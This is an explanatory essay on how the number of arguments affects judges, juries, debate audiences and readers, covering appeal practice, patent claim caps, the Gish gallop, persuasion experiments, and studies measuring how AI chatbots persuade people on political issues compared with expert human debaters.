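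Judges also have trouble deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Guthrie and colleagues asked judges about a barrel that fell from a warehouse and injured someone. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. Carelessly secured barrels fell 90% of the time and safely secured ones 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 carelessly secured ones and 999 safely secured ones would fall, so the chance that carelessness caused this accident was only 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, and about 40% chose the highest, 76–100%. Doctors did worse on a nearly identical medical problem, with fewer than 20% choosing correctly.

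Judges did better in one experiment, which asked whether a police officer had enough reason to search a car. Some judges did not know what the search would find, and others knew that it had turned up drugs and a gun used in a murder. In the first group, 24% thought the officer had enough reason, compared with 28% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Guthrie and colleagues suggested that the detailed law on searches made judges work through the question instead of relying on a first impression. These experiments show that trained judges make intuitive errors, but none varied the number of arguments, so they don't show that a larger number of claims causes those errors.

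### Many arguments on appeal

Appeal judges have often claimed that raising many points hurts the side that raises them. Robert Jackson, a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a judge's "receptiveness declines as the number of assigned errors increases", because a long list suggests that the lawyer has no confidence in any one of them. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge, said in 1982 that a brief with ten or twelve points created a presumption that none of them had merit.

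The Supreme Court quoted Jackson in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). David Barnes, who had been convicted of robbery and assault, complained that his court-appointed lawyer had left out arguments he wanted to raise on appeal. The Court held that the Constitution does not require a lawyer to make every argument that has some basis. It praised experienced advocates for "winnowing out weaker arguments" and concentrating on one central issue, or at most a few. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the client should decide which arguments to raise, with the lawyer's advice.

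Whether this advice is good depends on how judges react to weak arguments. Suppose a lawyer has one argument with a 20% chance of success and nine others with a 2% chance each. If the chances are independent and judges assess every argument on its merits, raising all ten gives a 33% chance of winning on at least one. If the long list makes judges so sceptical that every argument's chance halves, that figure falls to 18%, and the lawyer would do better to raise only the strongest argument, with its 20% chance.

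Success rates would not settle the matter, because lawyers who have one excellent argument may see no need to add others. Jackson and Aldisert were experienced, but they were reporting how they thought they reacted. A judge who presumes that a long list has no merit may also miss the one good argument in it.

### Rules on repetition, words and hours

Courts can also limit what advocates present. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a US judge may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value. One of these dangers is "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence", meaning more evidence for a point already established. A judge might exclude a fifth witness who saw the defendant at a party if nobody denies that the defendant was there. If the other side does deny it, a second witness who stood elsewhere in the room may be very useful.

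The rule addresses the problem of one reason being worded five ways and mistaken for five reasons. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which evidence merely repeats what the court already knows. A trial judge can do this without deciding who should win, and in a jury trial the jurors don't have to hear the excluded evidence.

A limit on length is easier to enforce. In the federal courts of appeals, the main brief on each side may normally contain no more than 13,000 words. This caps the amount of reading but not the number of arguments. A lawyer can write 6,500 words on each of two issues or 1,300 on each of ten. The limit gives lawyers a reason to be selective, because every weak argument takes space from a stronger one. Policy debaters weakened their time limits by talking faster. Lawyers cannot get round a word limit that way, but they can still replace explanations with bare assertions.

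Some judges also give each side a fixed number of hours for a trial. Time usually counts against the side asking the questions, so an hour spent cross-examining an opponent's witness leaves an hour less for questioning one's own. Long-winded lawyers therefore use up only their own side's time. But equal hours still favour the side that has less to refute.

### A claim budget for patents

Patent courts have gone further by limiting the number of arguments. A patent ends with a list of numbered claims, each defining something that others may not make, use or sell without permission. The owner can win by showing that the defendant infringed a single valid claim, so the defendant has to defeat every claim in the case. A flaw in one claim does not invalidate the others. Defendants challenge a claim's validity with prior art, which consists of earlier products or publications showing that the invention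 was obvious or not new.

The leading case on limits is *In re Katz Interactive Call Processing Patent Litigation* (2011), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases. Ronald Katz's company owned patents on automated telephone systems that ask callers to enter information on the keypad. In 25 lawsuits, it asserted 1,975 claims from 31 patents against 165 defendants in 50 corporate groups.

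Both sides accepted that the trial judge had to reduce the number of claims. Several defendants proposed 40 claims per lawsuit at first and 20 after discovery, when each side must hand over documents and other information. Katz proposed 50 per corporate group, falling to 20. The judge chose 40 per group, falling to 16, with no more than 64 across all the cases. That total allowed eight claims for each of the eight different invention descriptions in Katz's patents, and was about 3% of the claims Katz had asserted.

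Katz could exceed the limits by showing that an additional claim raised a question of infringement or validity that the selected claims did not. For example, if a defendant had answered a selected claim by saying that its telephone system worked differently, Katz would have to explain why that answer did not apply in much the same way to the new claim.

Two years later, a committee of judges and lawyers drafted a general version, the Federal Circuit Advisory Council's *A Model Order Limiting Excess Patent Claims and Prior Art* (2013). The average litigated patent contained 24 claims, and cases with more than 100 asserted claims were common. The committee thought unnecessary claims could help a party "hide the ball", because that party usually knew which claims it would end up pursuing, while its opponent had to prepare for all of them. The negative team in a policy debate has the same advantage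 when it raises ten objections but plans to keep only two.

The model order limits both sides, in two stages:

| Stage | Patent owner's claims | Defendant's prior art references |
|---|---|---|
| First selection | 10 per patent, 32 in total | 12 per patent, 40 in total |
| Final selection | 5 per patent, 16 in total | 6 per patent, 20 in total |

The owner makes the first selection within 40 days of the deadline for the defendant to produce documents showing how its product works, and the final selection within 28 days of the court's ruling on what the disputed words in the patent mean. Each time, the defendant chooses its prior art within 14 days after the owner chooses claims, so it knows which claims it has to answer. If the case involves only one patent, the limits per patent rise by half. Either side can ask for more, but it must give a good reason and explain why it needs those particular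 additions.

The council removed the order from its website after two days because the Federal Circuit had not endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Advisory Council Provides Unofficial Guidance to Further Streamline Patent Litigation* (2013). Trial courts could still copy it. In November 2013, Chief Judge Leonard Davis of the Eastern District of Texas, who had served on the drafting committee, introduced a revised version in his district. Squire Patton Boggs (2013) reported that Randall Rader, the Federal Circuit's chief judge and another member of the committee, praised it as an effort to "reduce pointless expense".

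The Texas court also had to decide what counted as one item. A defendant can argue that an invention was obvious because it combined two or more earlier ones. Six references can form 57 such combinations, so a limit of six references might still leave dozens of arguments to answer. In the final selection, the Texas order counts each combination as a separate reference, according to Fish & Richardson's *EDTX Imposes Early, Tight Limits on Asserted Patent Claims*. Any claim budget needs a similar rule, or advocates will put several arguments into each permitted item.

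### When a cap excludes a good claim

A limit on claims may force a patent owner to leave out one that would have won. IPWatchdog's *Preserving Due Process in Approaches to Narrowing Claims in Multi-Patent Lawsuits* (2019) argues that courts should start by presuming that an owner can assert every claim the patent office has granted. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2013) warned that simplifying patent cases might weaken protection of significant rights.

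Katz made this objection in court. The company feared that a judgment on the selected claims would prevent it from ever suing on the others, and argued that this would take its property without due process, the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees. It asked the trial judge to set the unselected claims aside for later. The judge refused, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal.

The Federal Circuit relied on the exception for distinct claims. The defendants had given examples of duplicates, and Katz's patents had a common origin, so the court had good reason to think that many of the 1,975 claims overlapped. Katz knew the patents best and could most easily identify any claim that raised a new question, but it had not identified one. It had argued only that the whole procedure was unfair, even though the trial judge had let it go over the limit to almost 100 claims. If Katz had shown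 that a claim was distinct and the judge had still excluded it, the Federal Circuit could have reversed the decision. The court added that a limit might also be unfair if it came too early for the patent owner to know which claims mattered.

This answers the complaint about duplicates well. It is less reassuring about distinct claims, because Katz never tried to use the exception, so the case did not show how well it works. A patent owner may also choose its claims badly even without a cap. In *Nuance Communications v. ABBYY USA Software House*, Nuance began with more than 140 claims from eight patents and narrowed the case voluntarily. The jury found that ABBYY had not infringed the three patents that went to trial, and the judge entered judgment against Nuance on all eight. Nuance appealed on due process grounds and lost, according to Foley & Lardner's *No Due Process Violation Where Judgment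 Entered on Patents Not Asserted*.

The main argument for these caps is that they save money and time. The Federal Circuit Advisory Council also asserted that a narrower focus would lead to better decisions, but it did not compare decisions made with and without a cap. A limit could make decisions worse if it cut claims that would have succeeded, or better if it gave the court time to understand the claims that remained. *Katz* shows that a strict limit can be lawful and practical, but not whether it makes decisions more accurate.

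### What cross-examination can expose

Caps reduce the number of points that need an answer, and lawyers can test the remaining ones through cross-examination. The lawyer for one side questions the other side's witness and may ask leading questions (ones that suggest their own answer), such as "You were not wearing your glasses, were you?" The lawyer chooses the point, and the witness has to commit to an answer in front of the people deciding the case.

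Questioning a witness works best when the lawyer has something to compare the answer with, such as an earlier statement that says the opposite, a payment from one of the parties, or the distance from which the witness saw the crime. It works badly when a witness sincerely identifies the wrong person, because there is no lie to expose and the witness may seem just as confident under questioning. Leipold and Abbasi mention bad eyewitness identifications and false confessions as factors in many known wrongful convictions.

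Questioning can also make accurate testimony worse. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-old children on a visit to a police station and later questioned them in the style of a cross-examination. Because the researchers knew what had happened on the visit, they could check every answer. Many children changed their earlier answers, both correct and wrong. Young children are unusually easy to lead, so the result is weak evidence of how often adult experts would do the same. It does show that changing an answer under pressure doesn't prove the first answer was false.

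A lawyer's question can introduce a claim without any evidence for it. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) had mock jurors read an account of a trial in which a lawyer's question implied something discreditable about an expert witness. Jurors thought less of the expert even when the expert denied it or the judge upheld an objection to the question. The same kind of question did not damage the credibility of the alleged victim. Courts require lawyers to have some factual basis for such questions, but a juror cannot easily tell whether a lawyer has one.

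The number of charges affects cross-examination too. A defendant who is innocent of one crime and guilty of another might want to testify about the first. Leipold and Abbasi point out that testifying in a single trial on both charges opens the defendant to questions about the second. A defendant who stays silent to avoid those questions has a worse chance of acquittal on the false charge. Separate trials would solve this, but US judges are reluctant to grant them, partly because they take more court time. The extra time may be less than it appears, since a defendant convicted in the first trial will often plead guilty to the remaining charges, and a prosecutor who loses the first trial may drop them.

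## The Gish gallop and experiments on the number of arguments

In the public debates on evolution that American creationists organised, a creationist would speak for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption, and a biologist then had to reply to the whole speech. The biologist could not keep the creationist on one point until they got an answer, as a lawyer can with a witness in court. Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, named this way of debating the "Gish Gallop" in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994). The name refers to Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, who usually had far more practice than his opponents. *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) reports that he had taken part in well over 300 debates by March 1994.

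The name now refers to making more claims than an opponent has time to refute. The claims do not have to be false. In a later definition that NCSE quoted in 2023, Scott described the flood of information as "accurate or not".

### Why a correction takes longer

In one of Scott's examples, a creationist tells the audience in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist debating the creationist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast species change, that the speed of evolution is a separate matter from whether it happened, and that a scientist's fame does not make a statement true. Scott thought most audiences would also need some background, because they knew so little basic science.

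Refuting a handful of claims may not be enough. Scott described listeners who accept that the creationist was wrong about fossils and radiometric dating, but still object that the biologist never answered the point about polonium halos, tiny rings in rock that some creationists cite as evidence against an old Earth. These listeners seem to have treated unanswered claims much as policy debate judges do, although no convention required it.

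Gish's success is still poor evidence that volume persuades people. Scott also wrote that sponsors sometimes advertised only to believers and that church buses lined up outside the halls. Many listeners may have thought the creationist won because they already agreed with him. Scott gave no figures for how many changed their minds.

Scott proposed a narrower debate in which one side would speak for 10 minutes on a single topic, the other would answer for 5, and the first would reply for 2. The sides would then swap roles for another topic. This gives the respondent proportionally less time than equal speeches do. At 10 seconds per claim and 40 seconds per refutation, the first speaker could make 60 claims, and the opponent could refute seven. The benefit therefore has to come from limiting each round to one topic. Sixty claims about one topic will overlap, so one explanation can answer several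 of them, and the audience only has to learn the background once. The Institute for Creation Research always refused this format, which Scott took as a sign that it would work.

Scott was willing to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask what else would have to be true if a claim were correct. This resembles cross-examination and stops the other speaker from moving on to the next claim.

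### The firehose of falsehood

Propagandists can exploit the same imbalance outside live, timed debates. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Paul and Matthews (2016) described Russian propaganda since about 2008 as fast, continuous and repetitive, produced in high volume through many channels by people who cared little whether it was true or even consistent. They thought traditional counterpropaganda would probably be inadequate against it.

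Their explanation of why this might work rests on psychology experiments about volume, multiple sources and repetition. They did not measure how many people Russian messages had persuaded, so their account depends on how closely those experiments resemble real propaganda. Parts of the model would also be hard to use in a debate, because a judge with a transcript can see when a debater contradicts an earlier statement and that all the claims on one side come from the same source.

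### Three arguments or nine

The best-known experiment on the number of arguments is by Petty and Cacioppo (1984). University students read a message in favour of requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students learned that the exam might start the following year, which gave them a reason to care, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The students then rated the proposal on scales such as good to bad.

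In *“Top 10” reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) quote a strong argument, that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. They also quote a weak one, that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

The effect of having nine arguments instead of three depended on the other two factors:

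| When the exam would start | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | More agreement | Less agreement |
| In ten years | More agreement | More agreement |

Students with nothing at stake were more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three strong ones, but students who might have to take the exam were more persuaded by the three strong ones.

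Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explain this pattern with two routes to persuasion. People who are willing and able to think about a message judge its arguments on their merits, while those who lack the motivation or the ability rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare the second group to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and guesses "b" because the last two answers were "c".

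Debate judges usually want to get the answer right, but they may not know enough to assess the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo expected that people in this position would also rely on simple cues. Their 1984 experiment did not test this, because it varied how much students cared, not how much they understood.

Counting arguments can be a sensible shortcut. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn a rule that "length implies strength" if the convincing messages they have encountered tended to be longer and more detailed. The rule fails when the speaker can make a message longer with almost no effort.

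Other experiments give less support to the idea that inattentive people judge by the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments. Those who did not expect to discuss it were swayed by whether they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference. Perhaps likeability was the easier cue, but the result means that a distracted audience will not always rely on the number of arguments.

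A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It again compared three arguments with nine, this time of moderate quality, and the number had no significant overall effect. For students who cared, this fits the earlier result, since moderate arguments might neither help nor hurt. But students who did not care should still have found nine arguments more persuasive than three, which should have raised the overall average.

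The definition of "strong" in these experiments is also a problem. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it, and weak if it produced mostly unfavourable ones. Given that definition, we should expect strong messages to persuade people who think about them. A false claim can be strong in this sense if readers have no way to tell that it is false. A judge who thinks hard may be more convinced by nine confident fabrications than by three.

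### Hearing the same claim again

Repeating a claim can make people believe it without giving them any new reason to. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Students gave higher ratings over time to the statements that appeared in every session, whether those statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

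Careful thought gives people some protection against repeated weak arguments. In three experiments, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive when people paid little attention to the content, but it no longer made weak arguments more persuasive when they paid more attention.

Repetition can also make one source look like several. In another experiment, people were just as persuaded by one expert organisation cited repeatedly as by four organisations cited once each, unless the text made clear that the four were independent.

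A limit on the number of different claims would not stop a debater from repeating one claim for the whole speech. A word limit would at least mean that repeating a claim leaves fewer words for other points.

### When weak reasons weaken strong ones

Extra material sometimes makes a case less convincing. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about a person from a few relevant facts, sometimes with irrelevant facts added. When participants judged how likely a man was to be a child abuser, adding irrelevant facts made their judgements less extreme. Nisbett and colleagues called this the dilution effect.

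Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found something similar when the additions were mildly positive. People thought a scholarship of $1,750 was more generous than one of $1,750 plus a $15 voucher for books. The people who designed the scholarship expected the voucher to make it look better. Weaver et al. suggest that people add up the value of each piece of information when they present it but average those values when they evaluate it.

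Weaver, Hock and Garcia tested this on real public health and voting campaigns. In their first study, smokers read either the US National Institutes of Health's ten reasons to quit, which included better-smelling clothes, or only the two strongest, about heart attacks and lung disease. On a seven-point scale, the average inclination to quit was 5.36 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. When the researchers asked 34 other people which version would persuade more smokers, 88% chose the list of ten.

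Participants also rated each reason separately. The two strong reasons averaged 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight averaged 5.79. Going from two reasons to ten therefore raises the total from about 13 to 60 but lowers the average from 6.61 to 5.95. The smokers' overall rating of how serious and risky smoking was fell from 6.39 to 4.80, a much larger drop than averaging alone would predict. The study had only 34 smokers, so the true effect could easily be much smaller.

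A second study with 107 students found a smaller difference. Their stated likelihood of voting averaged 6.25 when they were given three strong reasons and 5.54 when they were given ten reasons that included those three.

In a third study, on reasons to exercise, people who enjoy thinking hard were less inclined to exercise after reading ten reasons than after reading the best three, while people who do not enjoy it showed no significant difference. This fits the 1984 experiment, in which extra weak arguments hurt only among students who had a reason to read carefully. Weak extra claims are therefore most likely to help when the judge is not examining them and most likely to backfire when the judge is. Strong extra claims can help with either kind of judge. Dilution also gives some support to Robert Jackson's advice that appeal lawyers leave out their weaker points.

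### Suspicion of people who argue too much

A speaker can lose some trust by giving too many arguments, even good ones. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes an experiment in which 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of cold-brew coffee. Nine arguments made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. The brand's ratings rose slightly, and interest in trying the coffee did not change.

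In a second experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews by one person were no more persuasive than one. A third experiment, with 969 people, tested how many reviews it takes to make people suspicious. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they thought about three would be too many. But they already saw a reviewer who posted two as both more expert and more biased than one who posted a single review.

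*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), the later paper on this research, reports that making many arguments can clearly help when the audience cares most about expertise, but can clearly hurt when it cares most about whether the speaker is trying to persuade. Presenter Notes' *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* describes a similar result from a study of marketing claims. People's impressions of a product improved with up to three claims, but beyond that they became more sceptical. When the source had nothing to gain, further claims continued to help.

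This kind of suspicion may do little to limit the number of arguments in a debate. A reader who sees nine reasons for buying a coffee may suspect that the writer has a hidden motive. A debate judge already knows that both sides are trying to win, so the judge learns nothing new about motive from a ninth argument, which may still make the debater look knowledgeable.

The effect of giving many reasons also depends on whether the audience expects an explanation. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and Lai showed 60 people text-message conversations in which someone mentioned doing something, either without explanation or with four reasons. When the action was unusual and the other person had asked about it, the reasons made participants expect a more favourable reaction. When the action was ordinary, participants took the reasons as a sign that the speaker expected disapproval.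 The reasons then had no net benefit or harm, although the researchers' mathematical model had predicted that they could do harm. Judges in a debate have asked for reasons, so they are closer to the first case.

### Does it help to answer?

People sometimes advise against replying to a falsehood because they fear a reply will only draw attention to it. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, tested this advice in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Participants followed an interview with someone who denied established science, for example about vaccination, and then got a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both, or no reply. A topic rebuttal gave the scientific facts. A technique rebuttal explained what was wrong with the denier's way of arguing, such as picking only favourable evidence or demanding that a vaccine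 be perfectly safe.

When nobody replied, participants became less favourable to vaccination and similar behaviour, and less willing to do it themselves. Either kind of reply reduced these effects, and Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both worked better than using one. They also found no sign that replying backfired, even among groups they considered vulnerable, such as US conservatives.

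Technique rebuttals are practical for someone facing many claims because science deniers use the same few techniques on every subject. An advocate who can recognise them needs fewer facts about each subject. But the experiments took place online, and Brewminate's *Talking to science deniers is not entirely hopeless* notes that they did not test whether the method works in person or on committed deniers.

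Too many counterarguments might also make people defend the original claim, which researchers call the overkill backfire effect. Ecker and colleagues (2019) tested this in three experiments on claims whose truth was uncertain. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, even though participants rated them as moderately persuasive, so participants were not just counting arguments.

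These results suggest that a debater with time to give six good answers should give them. But in a gallop, the opponent has time to answer only a fraction of the claims, and neither set of experiments varied how many of a speaker's claims went unanswered.

### Refuting one claim and naming the tactic

The usual advice for answering a Gish gallop is to refute one representative falsehood thoroughly, tell the audience that the speaker is relying on volume, and return to one's own case. The Scientific American opinion article *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024) goes further, advising Kamala Harris to call Donald Trump a liar in their presidential debate "without bothering to refute each lie".

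Schmid and Betsch's results partly support this advice, since explaining a faulty technique worked as well as giving the facts. But their technique rebuttals identified an error in the denier's reasoning, whereas telling an audience that someone has made too many claims does not. A dishonest debater could also make this accusation against an opponent who has many good reasons, to avoid answering any of them.

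The audience also cannot easily tell whether the falsehood an opponent chooses to refute is representative. Suppose a debater makes 30 claims. A capable opponent can find and refute a false one whether three or 15 of them are false, so one successful refutation does not help the audience tell these cases apart. Random checks would help. If the judge picks three of the 30 claims at random and checks them properly, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 28% if three are false and 89% if 15 are.

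How well the advice works also depends on how the audience treats the other 29 claims. The "Yeah, but" reaction that Scott described suggests that some listeners will hold those claims against the side that ignored them.

### Attitudes are not verdicts

Most of these experiments measured attitudes after a message from one side. The exam experiment included no arguments against the exam, and the smokers heard none in favour of smoking. Researchers therefore know much more about whether nine arguments persuade people more than three when nobody responds than about what happens when an opponent refutes four of the nine. One exception is the simulated trial by Calder and colleagues, which gave the prosecution and the defence one, four or seven arguments each. But it measured how guilty people thought the defendant was, not whether their judgments were correct.

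Most of this research does not measure accuracy because the topics have no correct answer. A university can have good reasons for or against a comprehensive exam, so a student who changes sides after reading nine arguments has not necessarily made a mistake.

The size of a change in attitude also does not determine how many verdicts change. Suppose that judges' confidence in the correct answer is spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and that extra claims from the wrong side lower everyone's confidence by 5 percentage points. The one judge in eight who started between 50% and 55% now chooses the wrong answer. If all the judges had started between 60% and 80%, the same loss of confidence would have changed no verdicts.

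## AI persuaders: the number of claims in a conversation, and what a word limit changed

A chatbot can keep producing arguments for as long as someone talks to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how these conversations change political opinions. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team told 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, then rated it again. Across three experiments, 42,357 people gave 76,977 sets of answers, as some took part more than once.

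This is much like a consultancy, except that political opinions can't be checked against correct answers, so the experiments measure only how far people's opinions moved. Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants' final agreement with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation, and the average difference was 9.4 percentage points.

### Counting the claims

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out every checkable factual claim in more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. A version of the same model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages by hand, and their results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

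This count covers only checkable claims, such as "rents have risen by a fifth since 2020", so it leaves out many others that a debater could dispute, such as "everyone deserves a decent home".

Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The information prompt, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, produced the most claims and the most persuasion, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

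### What random prompts can and cannot show

Simply comparing conversations with many claims to those with few would be misleading. A curious participant might ask more questions, which draws out more claims, and might also be more willing to change their mind. Claims would then appear to persuade even if they had no effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by averaging over everyone who got the same prompt. Because they assigned prompts at random, curious and stubborn people should be spread evenly among the groups. The information prompt therefore caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion.

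The extra claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. A model told to use evidence may also write longer messages, sound more authoritative or choose better arguments. The researchers did not assign the number of claims, for instance by telling a model to make either five or 25 in the same number of words. The 0.30 figure is therefore still a correlation, although a much better one than comparing individual conversations would give.

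Another of their results suggests that persuasion also depends heavily on something other than the number of claims. For some open models, the researchers generated at least 12 drafts of each reply and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain would come from other qualities of the chosen replies.

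The gain in persuasion per added claim also varied between models. The final version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, published in *Science*, comes with detailed figures for four commercial models in the third experiment. The last column of the table below divides each model's gain in persuasion by the number of claims the information prompt added.

| Model | Claims per conversation: other prompts, information prompt | Points of persuasion: other prompts, information prompt | Points gained per added claim |
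|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9, 10.9 | 8.5, 10.4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4, 27.8 | 11.8, 15.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3, 22.3 | 10.5, 15.5 | 0.36 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0, 35.3 | 9.0, 11.8 | 0.13 |

Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet Grok-3 was clearly less persuasive. Only 45% of Grok-3's claims were accurate, compared with 72% of GPT-4.5's, so each model made about 16 accurate claims. Accuracy may not explain the difference in persuasiveness, since the two models differ in many other ways.

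The information prompt has not always made models more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants, on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for immigrants. It made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models much less so. With GPT-4.1, the plain prompt changed the share of people on the model's side by 17.1 points, and the information prompt changed it by 12.7. In the first experiment, which included GPT-4.1, the information prompt had no overall advantage. The experiments tested the prompt, not the number of claims, but much of the 2025 evidence about claims depends on what that prompt did.

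Models may also be making more claims than they used to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model given the same persuasion prompt made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The change of model is the obvious explanation for the increase, but this was not a controlled comparison.

### AI against expert persuaders

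If the number of claims persuades people, a human who has to type each one should be at a disadvantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. Three of their four experiments dealt with ten UK policy positions. Listeners typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all used the information strategy from the earlier study.

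| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points of persuasion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | The best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
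| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No human persuader in any group tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The best human persuader reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average.

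Among listeners who began by opposing the assigned position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it. Among those who talked with a human, between 24% and 34% did, depending on the group of persuaders.

Before the second experiment, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

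The 54% increase is smaller than it sounds. It amounts to 1.6 claims per conversation, which means that the debaters went from about three to somewhat under five. If each claim is worth 0.30 points, this would add half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. (The lead of 4.1 points in the table compares coached debaters with AI conversations in the same experiment. On the same basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

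In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional canvasser. The AI's instructions here were to explain what a donation would achieve, and the experiment did not test whether the number of claims caused the difference.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

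In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited some AI persuaders to roughly human message length and speed. Elite debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The constrained AI had a target of 51 words per message and waited an average of 92 seconds before replying.

Language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the planned conversations would need to average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words over the rest to reach 51 overall. The constrained AI's final average was 55 words.

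The limits cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive with the limits than without them, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

This is the closest these experiments come to testing a claim budget, although the researchers limited words and speed and let the AI decide how many claims to make. The AI partly made up for the limits by packing its claims more tightly, as lawyers can under a word limit. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation without the limits and 350 with them, a fall of more than 80%. The number of claims fell by only about two-thirds, so the AI went from about two claims per 100 words to more than three.

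### Was it the claims, the words or the wait?

Message length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered. A listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained AI's long, rapid messages may have given listeners less chance to do this. The constrained AI also seemed more human to listeners, which could have had a separate effect.

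Listeners' ratings suggest that the information in the messages mattered. With the word limits in place, ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by 6 to 7 points. But listeners might have reported learning less from shorter messages whatever they contained.

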